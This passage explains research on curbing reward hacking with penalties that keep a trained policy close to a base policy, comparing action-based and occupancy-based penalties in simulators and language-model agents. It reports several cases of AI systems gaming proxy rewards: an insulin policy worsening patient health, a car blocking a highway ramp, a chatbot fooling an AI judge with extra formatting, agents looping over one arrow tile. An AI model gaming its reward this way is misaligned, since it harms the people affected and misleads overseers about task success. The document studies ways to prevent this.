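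To describe where a policy ends up, Laidlaw and colleagues use its occupancy measure, the share of time it spends in each state, or in each pair of state and action:

μ(*s*, *a*) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × (probability of being in state *s* and taking action *a* at step *t*)

The sum runs over all steps from *t* = 0. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. For any reward function R, a policy's average reward is the sum of μ(*s*, *a*) × R(*s*, *a*) over all pairs. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same average reward, even if the reward depends on something the designer forgot to write down.

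A penalty on unusual actions compares the new policy's action probabilities with the base policy's in each state the new policy reaches, then averages the differences. If the patient's glucose is dangerously high, the new policy isn't penalized for letting it get that high, as long as the next dose is one the base policy might give at that level. By contrast, a penalty on occupancy measures penalizes the new policy for spending time in states the base policy rarely reaches.

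Laidlaw and colleagues measure the difference between the base policy's occupancy measure μ₀ and the new policy's μ with the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ μ(*s*, *a*) × (μ(*s*, *a*) / μ₀(*s*, *a*) − 1)

The χ² divergence is the average of the ratio μ/μ₀, minus 1. A quantilizer over whole policies keeps the same ratio at or below 1/*q*. Counting only whether the level is healthy, if the base policy spends 1 percent of its time outside the healthy range and the new policy spends 50 percent there, χ² is about 24. If the base policy spends only 0.01 percent of its time there, χ² rises to about 2,500. KL divergence, the usual choice for language models, rises from 1.6 to 3.9 for the same change. It grows with the logarithm of the ratio, so it penalizes reaching states that the base policy almost never reaches much less than χ² does.

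### A guarantee for states

The hackability theorem for the boat race showed that almost any proxy disagrees with the true goal somewhere. Laidlaw and colleagues only require a proxy to correlate with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. It may be completely wrong elsewhere. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

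Their Theorem 5.1 gives a lower limit on how much the true reward improves. Let *r* be the correlation, which must be positive, and let G stand for the new policy's gain over the base policy. Each gain is in standard deviations of the reward in question under the base policy. Then

G(true) ≥ [G(proxy) − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)] / *r*

The true reward is sure to improve if the proxy improves by more than a penalty. This penalty grows as the new policy's states and actions move away from the base policy's, and shrinks as the correlation gets stronger.

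The proof splits the standardized proxy into *r* times the standardized true reward and a leftover part, which has variance 1 − *r*² under the base policy. Nobody knows in which states the leftover part is high, but by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average can rise by at most √(1 − *r*²) × √χ² when a policy changes how much time it spends in each state. Any gain in the proxy beyond that amount must come from the true reward.

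With a correlation of 0.8 and a χ² of 0.25, the penalty is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the proxy rises by 0.4 standard deviations, the true reward rises by at least 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125. If the proxy rises by only 0.2, the lower bound is −0.125, so the true reward may have fallen.

The theorem requires that the new policy enter only state-action pairs that the base policy also enters. It also doesn't guarantee that an improvement is available. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which a better policy exists, by both the true reward and the proxy, but no policy gets the lower limit above zero. A designer who relied on the theorem in those cases would stay with the base policy, which is safe but forgoes the improvement.

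### Why penalties on actions give no such guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty based only on action distributions can guarantee an improvement in true reward. For any measure of difference in a broad family that includes KL and χ², and any way of scaling it, there is an environment in which some policy beats the base policy on the penalized score but does worse on the true reward.

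In the proof, an agent can move from a good state to a bad one but can't return. The proxy wrongly rewards the bad state but matches the true reward everywhere else. At each step in the good state, the base policy leaves with probability 1 − γ, and the new policy leaves with twice that probability.

| Discount factor γ | Chance of leaving per step, base and new | KL divergence between the actions | Good state's share of the time in the two states, base and new |
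|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% and 2% | 0.0039 | 50% and 33% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% and 0.2% | 0.00039 | 50% and 33% |

When the task is ten times longer, the difference between the actions shrinks to a tenth, but the difference in outcomes stays the same. However strict a designer makes the penalty, it won't prevent that difference in outcomes if the task is long enough.

This theorem is weaker than it may sound, because it fixes the penalty first and then constructs an environment to defeat it. A designer who knows how long a task lasts can set the penalty's strength accordingly. With rewards of +1 and −1, multiplying the KL penalty by about 250 would cancel the new policy's advantage in the first row, and multiplying it by about 2,600 would do so in the second. But a penalty that strong would also rule out many useful changes.

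Summing the penalty over a whole task, instead of averaging it, narrows the gap further. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that, without discounting, a KL penalty on the actions at every step is equivalent to a KL penalty on whole trajectories, and policies with similar trajectories must reach similar states. If both policies in the first row start in the good state, the base policy has a 63 percent chance of entering the bad state within 100 steps, and the new policy has an 87 percent chance. Their KL divergence over those steps totals about 0.17, which by a standard inequality allows these probabilities to differ by at most 29 percentage points. *TeamTR* (2026) uses a bound of this type for teams of language models, limiting the average divergence per token (a word or part of a word) to limit the shift in occupancy. Restricting actions therefore restricts outcomes, but the limit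 on each step must tighten as tasks get longer.

### Five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty in five environments, with five random seeds for each setting. The environments were the insulin simulator, a traffic simulator, a pandemic model in which the program sets the level of lockdown, a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes, and a chatbot trained on a learned model of human preferences.

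Most of these environments are too large to compute an occupancy measure exactly, so the researchers trained a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. The network's output estimates the logarithm of μ/μ₀, and the method turns this estimate into a deduction from the reward.

The table shows the median true reward at the best strength of each penalty, with the glucose and traffic rewards in thousands. Higher is better, so −47.6 is better than −72.6.

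| Policy | Glucose | Traffic | Pandemic | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −2.28 | −12.26 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 | −29.57 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, best penalty on actions | −73.4 | −1.29 | −12.20 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, best penalty on states and actions | −47.6 | −1.15 | −11.17 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 | −0.93 | −2.65 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the insulin policy was about eight times worse than the base policy. The unpenalized policy could depart from ordinary doses by any amount, so its result of −599.0 does not by itself show what nearly ordinary doses can do. Penalizing actions is a better test. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 21 combinations of penalty strength and divergence, and none beat the base policy. Weak penalties let the patient's health deteriorate, and strong ones only returned the policy to roughly where it had started.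 The best penalty on both states and actions cut the health risk by about a third and did nearly as well as training on the true reward.

In the traffic task, by contrast, penalizing actions worked. The program controls a few cars among human drivers where a ramp joins a highway. The true goal is a short average commute, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. In normal driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. Without a penalty, one of the program's cars stopped permanently on the ramp and blocked everyone behind it, which let the cars on the highway drive fast. Penalizing actions prevented this and improved on the base policy, from −2.28 to −1.29, close to the −1.15 from penalizing both states and actions. Penalizing states alone did worse, with −2.18 for χ² and −1.34 for KL. Penalizing actions probably worked because the harmful action was itself unusual, since human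 drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp and stay there.

Penalties on actions fail when harm comes from many ordinary actions, as in the insulin simulator, but they work when harm requires a strange one, as with the flamethrower. The pandemic column also shows that staying close to a base policy can limit performance. The best result there with any penalty was −10.24, from a KL penalty on states alone, far below the −2.65 from training on the true reward.

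### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty strength for these results by looking at the true reward, which a designer does not know during training, as Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. Both kinds of penalty had this advantage, so the comparison between them is fair, but the scores are probably better than a designer would get in practice. In the glucose task, three of the seven strengths tested for the χ² penalty on states and actions clearly beat the base policy, while the strongest penalty scored −113.3, well below the base policy.

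When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiments, they also found that some policies still visited state-action pairs that the base policy never visits, where the penalty should in theory be unlimited. The network that estimates the penalty had received too little training to detect these pairs. More training greatly reduced the visits. Liu and colleagues saw none in the glucose and pandemic simulators, but they caution that their network may have missed rare ones.

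Their own method trains a policy against the worst true reward that would still have the assumed correlation with the proxy. This gives a slightly better guarantee. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, a χ² of 0.25 and a proxy gain of 0.4, the true reward is guaranteed to rise by at least 0.14 instead of 0.125. But the designer still has to guess the correlation.

Sometimes no strength of an occupancy penalty is right. In June 2026, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, compared three policies in each of four small gridworlds. A cautious policy, which served as the base, had learned in a version of the world where cheating was impossible. An exploiting policy had learned from the faulty reward, and an intended policy from the true one. They then asked whether any strength of the penalty would rank the intended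 policy above both others.

Some invented numbers show how this can fail. Suppose the cautious policy earns 5 points of proxy reward, the intended policy 10 and the exploiting policy 30, and their divergences from the cautious policy are 0, 2 and 4. With a penalty of λ times the divergence, the intended policy beats the cautious one only if 10 − 2λ > 5, so λ must be below 2.5. It beats the exploiting policy only if 10 − 2λ > 30 − 4λ, so λ must be above 10. No λ meets both conditions, so the intended policy never comes first. The exploiting policy comes first when λ is below 6.25, and the cautious policy when λ is above 6.25.

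Opryshko and colleagues repeated the test with ten random seeds and two ways of turning a trained network into a policy. "Soft" policies favor actions in proportion to the network's ratings, and "greedy" policies take the top-rated action except for an occasional random move. The table shows the share of seeds for which at least one strength worked.

| Gridworld | Soft, χ² | Soft, KL | Greedy, χ² | Greedy, KL |
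|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Absent Supervisor | 100% | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| Tomato Watering | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Rocks and Diamonds | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In nine of the 16 combinations, no strength worked for any seed. The test only ranks existing policies, so it doesn't show whether training with the penalty would have found a fourth policy better than all three. The result is also consistent with Theorem 5.1, which doesn't guarantee the best policy.

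The base policy may explain much of the difference from the earlier tomato experiment, where the penalty worked so well. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their base policy on the true reward and added a 10 percent chance of a random action, so it was close to the intended behavior. Opryshko and colleagues' base policy had learned in a different version of the world, and the intended policy could be much further away. A penalty for distance is the same for an improvement and an exploit if both are equally far from the base policy.

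Opryshko and colleagues propose checking each new experience before a program learns from it. Their method predicts how the policy would develop with and without the experience, and rejects the experience if learning from it would lead to a policy that scores worse by the program's current standards. The method performed nearly as well as training on the true reward in all of their tasks. But it needs some initial data free of cheating, and they say it would not stop the boat in CoastRunners if the program had already learned to value the targets.

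### From chatbots to agents

For a chatbot that gives a single reply, penalizing actions alone is equivalent to penalizing states and actions together. The state is the user's prompt, which the model cannot influence, and the action is the whole reply. Each prompt-reply pair's share is the probability of the prompt times the probability of the reply given that prompt, so the prompt's probability cancels out of the ratio μ/μ₀. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the KL penalties also match if each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens can lead to any given text.

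The choice between KL and χ² still matters for chatbots. Training without a penalty lowered the base model's true reward from 16.37 to 9.16, while training with KL raised it to 16.81 and training with χ² raised it to 16.94. When another model compared the trained chatbots' replies with the base model's, the five chatbots trained with χ² each won between 52 and 54 percent of the time. Four of those trained with KL did about as well or slightly worse, but one won only 12 percent. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a KL penalty also kept a model from using extra brackets and formatting tags to fool an AI judge of its mathematics answers, although another method gave better final results.

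The two kinds of penalty start to differ once a model acts over many steps in a world that responds to it. Many sequences of commands can leave a computer with the same files, and the same command can have different results on different days. An agent might also reach a state nobody wanted, such as a customer database open to the public, through commands that administrators type every day. Laidlaw and colleagues predicted in 2024 that the difference would start to matter when developers trained language models over long conversations or with tools.

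Developers now do both, but penalties on states still seem to be rare in research on language-model agents. Longer training episodes do not replace them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a model on whole conversations with a simulated user and rewarded it for the average score of its replies. The model exploited many of the same weaknesses in the scorer as it had with single replies, for instance by asking many questions.

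In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models on text versions of several gridworlds, with a weak KL penalty on each token. One world is a simplified boat race that rewards the agent for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. The models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The larger ones collected about 22 points this way and scored about zero on the hidden measure of progress. Completing laps would have scored roughly 50 on both, so the models failed because they didn't search well enough, not because a strong optimizer went to an extreme. Çağatan and Zhao did not vary the strength of the penalty, so we can't tell from their result whether a stronger one would have helped. Staying close to the original models would not have been much use, because those models could hardly do the tasks.

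A penalty on states would have the same problem with a poor base policy, and it would also require the designer to decide what counts as a state. The penalty would apply to AlphaGo's ordinary wins if the state included every stone on the board, but not if it included only the winner. For an agent with access to email and the internet, the designer would need a description of the state that leaves out harmless novelties but includes the village well.

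Penalizing effects directly requires no base policy. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on a method that penalizes an agent for actions that greatly change how well it could pursue a range of other goals. The paper replaces those goals with any scoring functions the designer chooses and adjusts the strength of the penalty as the agent works, with a formal guarantee on how often the agent breaks the limit. An unusual action with small effects would then receive only a small penalty, but someone still has to choose scoring functions that register the effects people care about.
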